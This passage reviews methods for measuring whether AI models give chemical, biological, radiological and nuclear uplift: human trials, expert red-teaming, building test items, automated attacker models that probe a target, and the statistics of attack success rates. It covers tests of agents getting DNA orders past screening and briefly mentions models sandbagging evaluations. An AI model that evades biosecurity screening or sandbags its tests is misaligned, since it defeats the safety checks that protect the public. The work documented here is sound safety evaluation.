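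Models working alone often did better than novices using them, presumably because some novices distrusted correct advice or failed to ask for what they needed. Safeguards didn't seem to account for the gap, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses. The measured uplift is closer to a minimum than a maximum, because users will learn and newer tools need less skilful prompting.

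The different tasks probably explain the gap between 4.16 and Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42. A new generation of models can't explain it, because the two studies used several of the same ones. On a written test the model can supply the finished answer, while in a laboratory a person has to carry out the work, notice what went wrong and try again. The written study also measured accuracy, while the laboratory study measured completed work. A developer that ran only the written study would probably overestimate what novices can do in practice, and one that ran only the laboratory study could miss how much the models know.

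### Attack plans in all four domains

Written planning tasks fall between quizzes and laboratory exercises. Gupta and colleagues, working with specialists from the firm Nemesys Insights, tested an Amazon model before its release by asking novices to plan attacks in each CBRN domain. They first set threshold exceedance criteria, conditions that must all hold before they conclude that the model provides uplift. Some criteria define who counts as a novice, others specify the stages and scale of attack that the plans must cover, and the rest concern what the model contributes.

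Each domain had three groups. The first planned for a day without the model, then revised the same plans with it on a second day. The second planned without the model and stopped after the first day. The third had the model from the start. Comparing the third group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two measures how much the model helps people create a plan. Comparing the first group's plans before and after revision measures how much it helps people improve one. The paper's text gives a total of 527 participants, but the group sizes in its table add up to 531.

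Experts who did not know which plans involved the model graded every stage. Technical specialists judged the science, and operational specialists, with backgrounds in areas such as terrorism research, intelligence and policing, judged whether the attacker would be caught. When two graders disagreed strongly, another joined them. Gupta and colleagues then counted uplift as material if at least one measure passed two tests for both creation and revision:

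- The improvement was statistically significant, after a correction for the number of measures.
- It was at least 10% of the scale, for instance ten percentage points on an estimated chance of success.

Requiring a minimum effect size keeps researchers from treating a trivial gain as important just because a very large study detected it. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a study with dozens of measures less likely to find uplift by chance, but it also reduces power. If researchers test 20 measures at an overall significance level of 5%, each must pass at 0.25%. A domain with no statistically significant uplift may therefore still have uplift that the study was too small to detect.

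Three further criteria had to be met. They covered how often experts rated the model's instruction as equal to a specialist teacher's, whether the model gave instructions at all (checked by keyword), and how the plans' estimated chance of success compared with the record of real plots. The table shows the results for plans made with the model. Each estimated chance is the lower of the two expert panels' averages, followed by the threshold.

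| Domain | Expert-level instruction | Chance of delivery (threshold) | Chance of mass casualties (threshold) | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed | No |

For nuclear plans, delivery means obtaining and moving the material. The model gave expert-level instruction in all four domains, in far more than the required 10% of plans, but only the radiological domain met every criterion. Evaluators therefore can't use the quality of instruction alone to determine where a model adds to what people can find on the internet.

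The radiological result is a little surprising, since the main obstacle to a radiological attack is access to material, not knowledge. A written exercise may understate that obstacle, because graders had to judge each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded. A plan could earn high marks for its later stages even if the attacker would never have obtained the material. The threshold for delivery was also much lower than in the chemical domain, and it was based on only three successes in 42 known plots. Chemical plans had to reach 55%, because attackers had used the agent in about that share of chemical plots. These thresholds depend heavily on the record of past plots, and they don't measure uplift without a comparison to people working without the model.

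It is also unclear whether the radiological result met the study's own rule for material uplift, which requires improvement in both creation and revision. Gupta and colleagues describe a significant radiological gain only for creation, but elsewhere they describe the domain as slightly above the threshold.

The revision comparison lacked a control, since nobody revised a plan without the model. The first group had another four hours and a fresh look at its work, and either could have improved the plans. The chemical plans improved on operational measures after revision but not on scientific ones, and it is unclear how much of that gain came from the model. A fourth group revising with only the internet would have shown this. Separating creation from revision was still worthwhile, because in at least one domain the two showed significant changes in opposite directions, which a single average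 could have hidden.

Amazon responded by adding training data aimed at the radiological weaknesses and updating its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the changed model no longer exceeded the criteria in a retest, but they give no sample size or scores. Because the changes included filters, the retest was at least partly a safeguard evaluation. It supports releasing the model with its filters, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the underlying ability.

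### Small trials before a release

Anthropic has run human trials more regularly than most developers, but usually with far fewer people. In 2024 it tested Claude 3 with 30 experts in three groups and found no significant uplift, according to Gupta and colleagues' summary. A laboratory trial with eight people the following year also found no evidence of uplift.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the trial design Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed scoring guide. None of the six other developers the institute examined had a comparable trial.

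Gupta and colleagues report the resulting ratios as 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4, without confidence intervals. As a rough estimate, if each group had nine people and individual scores typically varied by half the group's average, the 95% interval would run from about 1.6 to 4 for Opus 4 and from about 1.1 to 2.7 for Sonnet 4. With intervals that wide, the trial could not have shown that Opus 4 was above a limit of 2 or that Sonnet 4 was below it. The same problem affects Anthropic's trials with trained biologists, in which Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 scored just below 2.

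In 2026 Anthropic moved towards harder, more open-ended tasks. Its February system card for Opus 4.6 included a trial of creative biology, and its April card for Mythos Preview included two, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. By June, Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

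On 9 November Anthropic released a successor, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results from human participants in its system card. Teams worked on two scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements, with 16 participants in each. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

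Anthropic can learn from these figures how biologists use the model and where it falls short, but the figures are opinions about what would have happened without it. Graders may be poor at guessing how long a task would take, and the rise from 8.4 to 15 days could partly reflect different teams or submissions. Participants' views are also unreliable. In the laboratory trial, people without models became more convinced over six weeks that a model would have helped them, while people who had one became less convinced that it helped. A comparison group working on the same problems for several weeks would give much better evidence.

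thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model does not cross CB-2 but complains that it is unclear what result would have changed the decision. MCNAIR had already urged Anthropic in September to expand its evaluations with human participants.

The trial in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how little a study with so few participants can establish. Before the company published Beam's weights, ten people without scientific training used the model to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model, for the same task. They had five hours and could use only their assigned model. An expert scored the plans against 14 requirements.

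The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of the ten people using Kimi scored zero, as did nine of the ten using Beam, so the median was zero in both groups. One person using Kimi scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average would fall to about 1.1.

Reflection AI acknowledges that the sample was small and the difference not significant, but still concludes that neither model offers material biological uplift to novices. The trial cannot support this conclusion because it had no internet-only group. It could at most compare Beam with Kimi K3, and so many scores were zero that it could hardly do even that. Reflection AI's decision to release Beam depends on the narrower question of whether Beam adds to the risk from models already available, and a rival model is a reasonable baseline for that. But a group of ten may include no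 skilled user of Beam, in which case their scores would reveal little about what such a user could achieve. Even if none of the ten does well, up to 26% of similar people might, at 95% confidence.

The one participant out of 20 who scored 56 also deserves more attention than an outlier usually gets. The concern here is that a few unusually capable or persistent people might get much further than everyone else, and this person apparently did. The useful next step would be to read their conversation with the model, then test whether others could get the same help.

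## Turning expert probing into repeatable tests

A specialist who read that conversation could judge whether the model gave real help. In expert red-teaming, the specialist also conducts the conversation, choosing each question based on the last answer. This works well for discovering what a model can do, but it is hard to track progress this way because no expert can hold the same conversation with the next model. Evaluators therefore try to turn what experts discover into fixed tasks that software can rerun.

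### What experts find in long sessions

Anthropic wanted to turn the results of expert probing into automated tests at least as early as 2023. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a project in which biosecurity specialists spent more than 150 hours over six months probing one of the company's models. They first defined what would count as dangerous: which pieces of information, in what combination, and how accurately and how often the model would have to supply them. They then worked with a version without the monitoring used on Anthropic's public products. The model seldom produced expert-level knowledge in most areas, but it did so frequently in some. Anthropic expected this kind of work to take 100 hours or more in any domain.

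Experts spend most of their probing time on follow-up rather than on the obvious questions. For example, they check an answer against their experience, ask the model to explain a doubtful step, or tell it that the step failed and see whether it finds the cause.

Specialists catch errors that look plausible but would ruin the work. In a small trial of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic found that even the best plan written with the model's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. A grader without the right training might have missed them because the plan was fluent and detailed.

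Experts also notice what an answer leaves out. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 15 specialists in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations rated 942 answers from an open model. The answers averaged 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy but only 4.75 for completeness. A completeness score of 4 means an answer has some of the relevant steps but probably not enough to carry out the task. The specialists still estimated, on average, an 81% chance that an ordinary user would accept the answer. Someone who checked only accuracy would have overestimated how useful the model was.

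A fixed test that scores only the requested answer would miss unrequested help, which is sometimes the important part of a response. In April 2026, David Relman described testing a chatbot that added steps to a hypothetical attack without prompting. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he told the New York Times, as quoted by SFist, a San Francisco news site. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Experts said that an attack would still take significant expertise.

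Transcripts can't settle this dispute without a comparison group, and a single session doesn't show how often a model gives dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one suitable question in 200. An expert who asks 200 such questions has a 63% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). If the expert reports only the most alarming exchange, readers can't tell whether the rate was one in 200 or one in two. To estimate the rate, evaluators need to use a fixed set of questions, ask each one repeatedly and count every answer.

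### From a finding to a test item

Outside testers of Amazon's Nova models moved from open-ended probing to set questions. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) reports that Nemesys Insights began with human red-teaming on radiological and nuclear materials, then evaluated answers to prompts and ran uplift studies.

Suppose a specialist notices that a model writes convincing experimental plans but tends to leave out control samples, which reveal contamination. To turn this finding into a test item, the evaluators first separate the skill they want to test, recognizing when a result is untrustworthy, from the dangerous project in which the specialist noticed the problem.

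Next they write a proxy task in which a laboratory tests a beefburger for horse DNA and gets a positive result, but never tested a sample containing no meat. The model has to explain why the result doesn't yet prove anything. A novice may blame the butcher, while a specialist will suspect that horse DNA from an earlier test contaminated the equipment.

Testing a model with a harmless microbe in place of a dangerous one can give misleading results. Ackerman and colleagues point out that the public record contains less laboratory guidance on microbes associated with weapons than on ordinary ones, but more history of military use. A model could therefore perform better or worse with the dangerous microbe than with its substitute. One version of their benchmark leaves the microbe's name blank for evaluators to fill in. This makes the test more realistic, but only trusted evaluators can use it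 fully.

The evaluators write the scoring guide before they see any model's answer. In the burger example, they might give one point for identifying the missing control and another for explaining how contamination could produce the same result. General advice to repeat the experiment would earn no points. For longer tasks, a fatal error should cap the score, since a plan with nine good steps and one fatal error still fails. A clear guide also makes it easier to automate the scoring later.

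A second expert then answers the question without seeing the guide. If the two disagree, the question may be ambiguous or the first expert may be wrong. *BioTIER* (2026) used a stricter review. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review and get the reviewers' unanimous approval. The team then wrote more prompts to fill gaps in coverage and checked them the same way. BioTIER tests safeguards, with 398 prompts that a model should refuse and 144 that it should answer, but the same procedure would work for a capability test.

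Other experts then take the test to give evaluators a baseline for the model's score. A score of 60% may be impressive if specialists average 22%, but unremarkable if they average 95%. The comparison is fair only if the experts have enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try.

Finally, the evaluators keep most of the test items private, because developers may train later models on published questions and answers, even by accident. They can still publish a few examples to show outsiders what the test is like.

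### Seven thousand candidates, a thousand items

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of process on a large scale in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*. They divide a bacterial attack into broad categories, smaller elements and specific tasks. For each task, they list what an attacker might need to find out, then write the exact prompts to give the model. Evaluators can then trace a low or high score to a particular part of an attack. The structure also covers non-biological work, such as avoiding detection, and questions that attackers with different levels of skill might ask.

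This structure also guards against a misleading average. Ackerman and colleagues explain that a model might fail 75% of the questions while the 25% it answers provide fairly complete instructions for one task. Its low overall score would look reassuring, even though someone attempting that task would have most of what they needed.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 7,000 candidate prompts through web-based prompt writing, red-teaming and a search of existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates, tested whether each prompt could reveal uplift and checked its quality, which left 1,010 prompts, or about 14% of the candidates. Many of the rejected prompts may have been clear but redundant, or too easy to answer with a search engine.

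The uplift check is directly relevant to the companies' argument about public information. The team kept a prompt if the answer might not be on the web, if the prompt was too complex for a simple search, if finding all the information would take a long time, or if a search gave an inaccurate answer.

In the trial with 942 answers, 10% exceeded the lower of two risk limits for accuracy, completeness and hazard all at once, and 1% exceeded the higher limit. Ackerman and colleagues treat high ratings as a sign of uplift because they had already screened the prompts against search tools. This is a reasonable inference, but nobody compared people with and without the model. The inference also weakens as more information appears online and search engines improve.

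*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) criticises the framework for concentrating on separate tasks without an explicit scale for how far an answer moves someone towards harm. Grading also takes a lot of expert time. In the trial, 15 specialists each rated 200 to 400 answers, producing 3,000 to 6,000 sets of ratings in total. The prompts are easy to rerun, but as long as people have to grade the answers, experts will have to repeat this work for each new model.

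### Tests for models that use tools

A program can check the results of some tasks directly. This is particularly useful for testing agents, models that can run code, search the web and operate other software. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) contains three such tasks, built at SecureBio and a partner organisation, Active Site. In the first, the agent designs pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence. In the second, it tries to get a sequence past the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In the third, it programs a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA.

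Liu and colleagues followed seven design principles. They recommend testing skills that could contribute to serious harm, giving agents realistic tools, covering a variety of abilities and choosing tasks that match steps in a chain leading to harm. Scoring should be objective, and the test should be quick to run on many models. Evaluators should also report how human experts performed and describe those experts precisely.

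For that comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with doctorates or equivalent industry experience who had also programmed in Python for at least two years. The biologists spent 175 hours on the tasks in total. They had up to five hours for each task and received $200 per task. They could not use AI, and the researchers checked screenshots of their work. Eight models attempted each task ten times. A score of 1 means an attempt met all the criteria.

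| Task | Experts' average score (number of experts) | Range of model scores | Models with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 0.33 (12) | 0.70 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| Getting past order checks | 0.22 (13) | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 of 8 |
| Programming the robot | 0.20 (9) | 0.51 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |

Every model with a score beat the median expert. Three models refused every attempt at the order checks and another refused more than 90%, so the test can't be used to judge how capable those four are. Models did best on tasks with well-documented methods and worst on the order checks, which have no published procedure.

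The averages exaggerate the models' lead. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75 on designing DNA pieces, more than twice the experts' average, but ranked only at the 58th percentile among them. About five of the 12 experts did at least as well. Some very low scores must have pulled the average down, and Liu and colleagues found programming mistakes in several experts' work. Biologists would normally use a dedicated design program for this task instead of writing code, so experts with their usual tools would have been a fairer comparison.

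Liu and colleagues also checked the robot task in a real laboratory. They gave o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, a kit's instructions and photographs of the robot's work area. A human assistant ran the model's code and returned any error messages until the code worked. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts joined the DNA correctly. This is good evidence that the computer task resembles real laboratory work, but three successes in three attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 37%. The model also did better in the laboratory than in the computer test, perhaps because the assistant returned errors to it. A score of 0.9 on the computer test therefore doesn't mean a 90% chance of success in the laboratory.

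RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could use specialised biological software. Its 61 questions about which program suits a task each had a multiple-choice and an open version. The multiple-choice version offered 53 programs, so guessing rarely helped. In that version, six of the seven models scored above 80% on simple questions about what the programs do. All seven did worse when the questions described a particular design project, partly because some models refused to answer. The two sets also contained different questions, so the drop doesn't prove that models struggle to apply what they know.

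Lee and colleagues then asked agents to operate two programs, one that predicts the effects of viral mutations and one that designs proteins. For the prediction task, they removed the tables of results from the published paper and the program's files, so that agents had to calculate the answer. Each agent attempted each version of the task ten times, and its final answer had to be within 0.01 of the correct figure. Agents that didn't refuse often succeeded but weren't fully reliable.

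Many of the failures came from a single slip in a calculation or in handling data, and adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help, which suggests that the difficulty was often not biological. Lee and colleagues think a person who asked follow-up questions could have prevented many of these failures, even without knowing the software. If so, the score of an agent working alone understates what it could do with such a person's help. For the protein task, they scored whether the agent carried out the design process and did not test whether the protein would work. A high score is therefore evidence of skill with the software, but not of an ability to design a working protein.

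### Drafting new items with a language model

Experts write questions slowly, and a test with few questions gives noisy scores, so a language model can help by drafting variants. Evaluators give it an approved question, the skill that question tests and the scoring guide, then ask for versions with a different setting or hidden fault. The burger question might become one about fish DNA in river water, in which someone has mixed up two sample labels. Evaluators need to give the drafting model only the safe proxy task, not the dangerous conversation that inspired it.

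Experts then accept, correct or reject each draft. They should answer the question themselves before looking at the proposed answer, because they are more likely to miss an error once they have read a confident answer. They should also record why they reject drafts, since their reasons can improve the instructions for the next batch. If the evaluators mix in questions written by people, they can check whether the reviewers are equally strict with human-written and generated questions.

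Whether this saves time depends on how many drafts survive:

Expert time per accepted item = review time per draft / share of drafts accepted

Suppose an expert needs two hours to write a question and ten minutes to review a draft. At the biothreat benchmark's 14% yield, each accepted question would take about 70 minutes of review, around 40% less time than writing one. If experts accept fewer than about 8% of the drafts, writing the questions themselves would be faster.

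### How test items mislead

A model can easily produce 200 questions that are really 20 questions in different words. Ackerman and colleagues warn that when ten or twenty prompts depend on the same underlying ability, an improvement in that one ability can look like broad progress. The repetition also makes scores seem more precise than they are. If n is the number of items, m the number of variants of each scenario and ρ the correlation between results on variants of the same scenario, the number of independent items is effectively

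n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 200 items, ten variants per scenario and a correlation of 0.8 between variants of the same scenario, the test is about as precise as one with 24 independent items. A score of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, compared with 7 if all 200 items were independent. *BioDisclose* (2026) accounts for this by labelling variants of the same scenario and calculating confidence intervals by scenario. Evaluators can also limit the number of variants per scenario and ask reviewers to reject any draft that needs no new reasoning.

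Questions may also be easier for the model that wrote them, because it drew on what it already knew. Evaluators can test for this by having two models draft questions and then answer both sets. For example, model A might score 80% on its own questions and 65% on model B's, while model B scores 79% on its own and 66% on model A's. A difference in difficulty between the sets can't explain this result, because it would make both models do worse on the same set. The safest solution is to draft the questions with a model unrelated to the ones under test. Keeping only the questions that a current model gets wrong has the opposite effect, making that model look weaker than it is.

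Leaked answers are a particular problem for agents that can search the web, because they may find the answer in a published paper. The agents in RAND's prediction task could have done this if the tables had not been removed. Comparing scores on published and unpublished questions can reveal a leak, if experts find the two sets equally hard. The biothreat benchmark has no answer key to leak, but it therefore needs human graders.

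Other items have shortcuts that require no biology. A model may pick the right option in a multiple-choice test because it is longer or more carefully worded than the others. Evaluators can check for this by showing the model only the answer options, without the question. They can also give the test to programmers with no training in biology. Liu and colleagues say their test's most important limitation is that agents can largely complete its tasks by writing code once they have found and understood the relevant biological information.

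Whether a shortcut matters depends on whether it would also work outside the test. If good programming is enough to make a laboratory robot join DNA, the model has a real capability, even if it understands little of the biology. Guessing an answer from the wording of the options is no use in a laboratory.

### When models outgrow a test

Even a carefully written test stays useful for only a limited time. The strongest models now score more than twice the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test, so evaluators learn very little about how a new model differs from its predecessors by finding that it beats the experts.

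The test isn't fully saturated, as the best of these models still gets about 40% of the questions wrong. But it doesn't reliably separate the strongest models. With 322 questions, a score near 58% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the difference between Mythos 5 (59%) and Mythos 5.1 (58%) could easily be chance. Experts may also disagree on some of the questions the models get wrong, in which case no model could reach 100%.

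High scores on older tests did not reliably indicate uplift either. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that GPT-4 correctly answered 60–75% of the questions on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, but that the early human trials found no significant uplift. Those trials could have missed a real effect.

When a test becomes too easy for models, evaluators can replace it with longer or less familiar tasks. To keep the new scores comparable with the old ones, they can run both tests on several of the same models and reuse some old questions in the new test. They also need new sessions with experts, because a fixed test covers only the abilities that someone has already thought to measure.

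## Running an automated attacker against the model

An automated attacker is a language model that questions the model being tested. Unlike a fixed set of questions, it can follow up on answers as an expert would, including answers nobody expected. Its questioning is less perceptive than a specialist's, but evaluators can repeat it on every new model.

### Four parts and a feedback loop

The system has four parts. A scenario set lists the situations and goals to test, and an attacker model writes attempts against the target, which is the model under evaluation. A judge, which is an automated grader, scores each answer and sends the score back so the attacker can revise its next attempt.

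Watch repair can serve as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In one scenario, a novice has cleaned an old mechanical watch, which now gains ten minutes a day. The attacker plays the novice and tries to get a diagnosis and a remedy from the model. The scoring guide gives one point each for a likely cause, a way to confirm it and a workable repair.

The target's first answer is to adjust the watch's speed. The judge gives this no points because it treats only the symptom. The attacker then adds detail about the tools used for cleaning. The target answers that a tool may have magnetised the hairspring, and that a compass needle would reveal this. The judge gives this answer two points, and the attacker's next prompt is about the repair.

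Dalal, Kasarla and Laino built a prototype of this loop for biosecurity at a student hackathon, using $15 of computing credits (*Biorisk-gym*, 2026). Each of their 12 scenarios specified a stage of an attack, a person for the attacker to play, an opening message and a difficulty level. The target gave six answers per scenario, and the judge scored each one.

Larger systems also learn from one conversation to the next. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Microsoft Research that records every test and calculates the average risk score for each category of risk. It first tests every category, then devotes more of its tests to those with high averages, while still returning to those it has tested little. With the watches, it might try cleaning, timing and broken parts, find that the target gives the most help with timing, and use most of its remaining attempts on that.

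### Fixed scenarios and open search

Zhang, Lv and colleagues compared this adaptive search with replaying a fixed set of prompts. The search found more failures in every target for which they had a comparison. They warn that the results describe what the search finds, not how often failures occur in real use. A search that concentrates on areas that produce failures will have a high success rate partly for that reason.

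Open search is a poor way to track models over time because each model faces different tests. Evaluators need a fixed set of scenarios to compare model generations, and an open search to find what the fixed set misses. Once experts have checked what the search finds, evaluators can add it to the fixed set.

The search selected the new items because they worked on one model. Some will have worked by luck and will do worse on the next model even if it is equally capable. Rerunning the items on the old model as well removes the effect of that luck from the comparison, but the items will still favour topics on which the old model was strong.

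### Single questions and long conversations

A capability evaluation that uses only single questions will probably miss some of what a model can do. To estimate how much, Dalal and colleagues ran their 12 scenarios on three models. In 14 of the 36 conversations (39%), a later answer scored higher than the first. They concluded that single questions systematically underestimate the risk.

The data are weaker evidence of escalation than they look. If the six scores in a conversation varied at random, the highest would come after the first answer five times in six. Llama 3.3 70B, which showed the strongest escalation, peaked after the first answer in 10 of 12 conversations, which is the same rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never peaked after the first answer, but its average peak was 0.047 with a standard error of the same size. One positive score and eleven zeros would give that result, so most of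 its conversations probably had no peak.

A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of queries, matching each six-turn conversation with six independent attempts at a single question. If the conversations still scored higher, the gain would come from the follow-up questions.

### Rewarding success and variety

The basic loop dates from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), in which an attacker model wrote 500,000 questions for a chatbot and a classifier identified offensive replies. About 3.7% of the questions produced one. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the classifier rated a reply as offensive. The rate rose above 40%, but the attacker kept repeating one approach that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible."

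Two years later, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this problem in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They first used a language model to generate a varied list of goals, with a rule for grading attempts at each. They then trained an attacker to achieve those goals, and rewarded it both for succeeding and for making attempts that differed from its earlier ones.

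*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a small attacker, trained at NVIDIA, that is more flexible than earlier systems because it works from goals written in ordinary language. A larger model turned each goal into specific examples and a scoring guide. The attacker also improved at goals it had never seen in training. This approach could be useful for CBRN, where few ready-made graders exist, but a scoring guide written by a model will have the same gaps as the model's knowledge. CART doesn't train its attacker, and gets variety by requiring later tests to differ in setting and format.

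Rewarding success alone still narrows the search. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much variety an attacker keeps as it trains:

Diversity retained = average distance between the trained attacker's attempts / average distance between the untrained attacker's attempts

The distance measures how different two texts are in meaning, and Tava compared only attempts at the same goal. After 24 updates to the attacker, three separate runs retained 63%, 61% and 63% of the original variety, while the success rate of first attempts rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Someone tracking only the success rate would have seen steady improvement and missed the loss of variety. It is unclear how far this applies to CBRN, because the goals came from a general, public test and Tava's planned second test set leaves out chemical and biological requests.

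For a capability evaluation, covering the subject matters more than varying the wording. An evaluator who sends a thousand rewordings of the same request for a watch diagnosis learns nothing about whether the model can explain how to reassemble the watch. Evaluators should therefore report how many attempts went to each skill and each stage of the scenario. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) treats a high success rate and varied attacks as joint objectives. However, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 66 gave a success rate and only 11 measured the diversity of the attacks.

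### Budgets and stopping rules

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of eight works is 34% (1 − 0.95⁸). Evaluators should say whether they are reporting the per-attempt rate or the rate over several attempts, and state the length of the conversations and the tools available to the target. The number of attempts should also fit the threat scenario, because a patient adversary can try many times.

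Stopping at the first success is reasonable for proving that a capability exists, but it inflates the estimated success rate. If the true rate is 5%, an evaluator who stops at the first success and divides one by the number of attempts will get about 16% on average, because lucky early successes produce very high estimates. To estimate a rate, evaluators should fix the number of attempts beforehand. In an open search, they might instead agree to stop once a set number of attempts has produced no new kind of finding.

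Tava's experiment shows how easily a stopping decision can depend on the results. The experiment counted diversity as reduced only if the whole confidence interval for the diversity retained fell below 0.75 and some other conditions were met. All three runs missed the criterion at the first two checks. Tava decided to end training after the third check, partly because of the budget, but only after interim results had put all three intervals below the limit. All three runs then passed. Tava acknowledges that this makes the reported intervals nominal, meaning that their true reliability may be lower than 95%. The fall in diversity is probably too large to be an artefact of when training stopped, but a borderline result obtained this way would be hard to trust.

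### Why a success rate doesn't measure capability

Most published success rates measure whether the target model complied with a request. If a developer trains a model never to discuss watches and it refuses all 100 attempts, the attacker's success rate is 0%, although the model may know as much as a master watchmaker. The rate would be 100% for a model that answers every request, even if its instructions always put the parts back in the wrong order and the watch doesn't run.

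Even in safeguard testing, the attack success rate depends on what the judge counts as a success. Wan and colleagues found that two judges gave success rates of 1.9% and 7.7% for the same 520 answers. In their human labels, an answer to a request about weapons counted as a success if it supplied steps, even steps that would not work. This rule is sensible for a safeguard evaluation, because a model that supplies any steps has failed to refuse, but in a capability evaluation it would count worthless answers as dangerous.

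Training against misuse can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks without removing much of the model's knowledge. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, trained a small Llama model to refuse dangerous requests, and the success rate of attacks fell from 59.7% to 3.0%. The training rewarded refusals and safe answers, so there is little reason to think it removed the model's knowledge of biology.

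Scores that combine willingness and knowledge are particularly hard to interpret. Dalal and colleagues multiplied a rating for engagement by the sum of the ratings for specificity and accuracy, and called the result an uplift score. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.716 at its peak and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.047, although Sonnet is a much newer and generally stronger model. Sonnet's low score mostly reflects refusals. The metric also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody attempted the tasks without a model.

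Evaluators therefore have to choose the version of the target according to the question they want to answer.

| Target version | Question it answers | How to treat a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A version that does not refuse, without filters | What can the model do? | As a missing result, which says nothing about ability |
| The released model without external filters | How well does its refusal training hold? | As a success for the training |
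| The complete product, with filters and monitoring | What can a user get? | As a success for the safeguards, with logs to show which one worked |
| Published weights that evaluators have modified | What can someone who downloads the model get? | As a sign that the modification was incomplete |

The attacker's job also depends on which version of the model is being tested. With a complete product, the attacker looks for ways the safeguards fail. With a version that does not refuse, its job is elicitation, which involves asking precise questions, supplying realistic results and requesting corrections. In that case, the judge should score whether the answers are correct and complete. An attacker trained only to get past refusals may be bad at elicitation. Even with a good attacker, the model may score below its ability, for instance because it is sandbagging.

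An answer that looks correct may still fail in practice. In *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory followed up some of its automated findings with laboratory checks.

### What "nothing found" supports

If no test case produces harmful output, Perez and colleagues wrote, this is evidence of low risk only "on the distribution of tested cases." With some assumptions, evaluators can quantify that risk.

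Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 attempts and no success, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, the evaluators would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a success. Meng and Zhang use a two-sided interval, which gives a bound of 1.2%. They also report that their automated attacker had no successes "under the tested protocol." Readers need the number of attempts to turn a statement like that into a bound.

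A bound of 1% per attempt still allows a high chance of success over many attempts. If the true rate were 1%, a person who made 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attempts by one attacker aren't independent either. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten variations on each of 30 scenarios. If all ten variations always succeed or fail together, the evaluators have only 30 independent results, and the bound rises to 9.5%. If the correlation between variations is 0.5, the formula for repeated test items gives about 55 effective attempts and a bound of about 5%. Evaluators cannot estimate the correlation from a search in which every attempt failed, so they must either estimate it from another target on which some attempts succeeded or use the cautious bound of 9.5%.

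When an attacker revises its attempts, each one depends on those before it, so the attempts can't be treated as independent trials. The simplest solution is to treat a complete run, from a fresh start to the end of its budget, as one trial. If the 300 attempts came from 20 runs of 15, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a run succeeds is about 14%.

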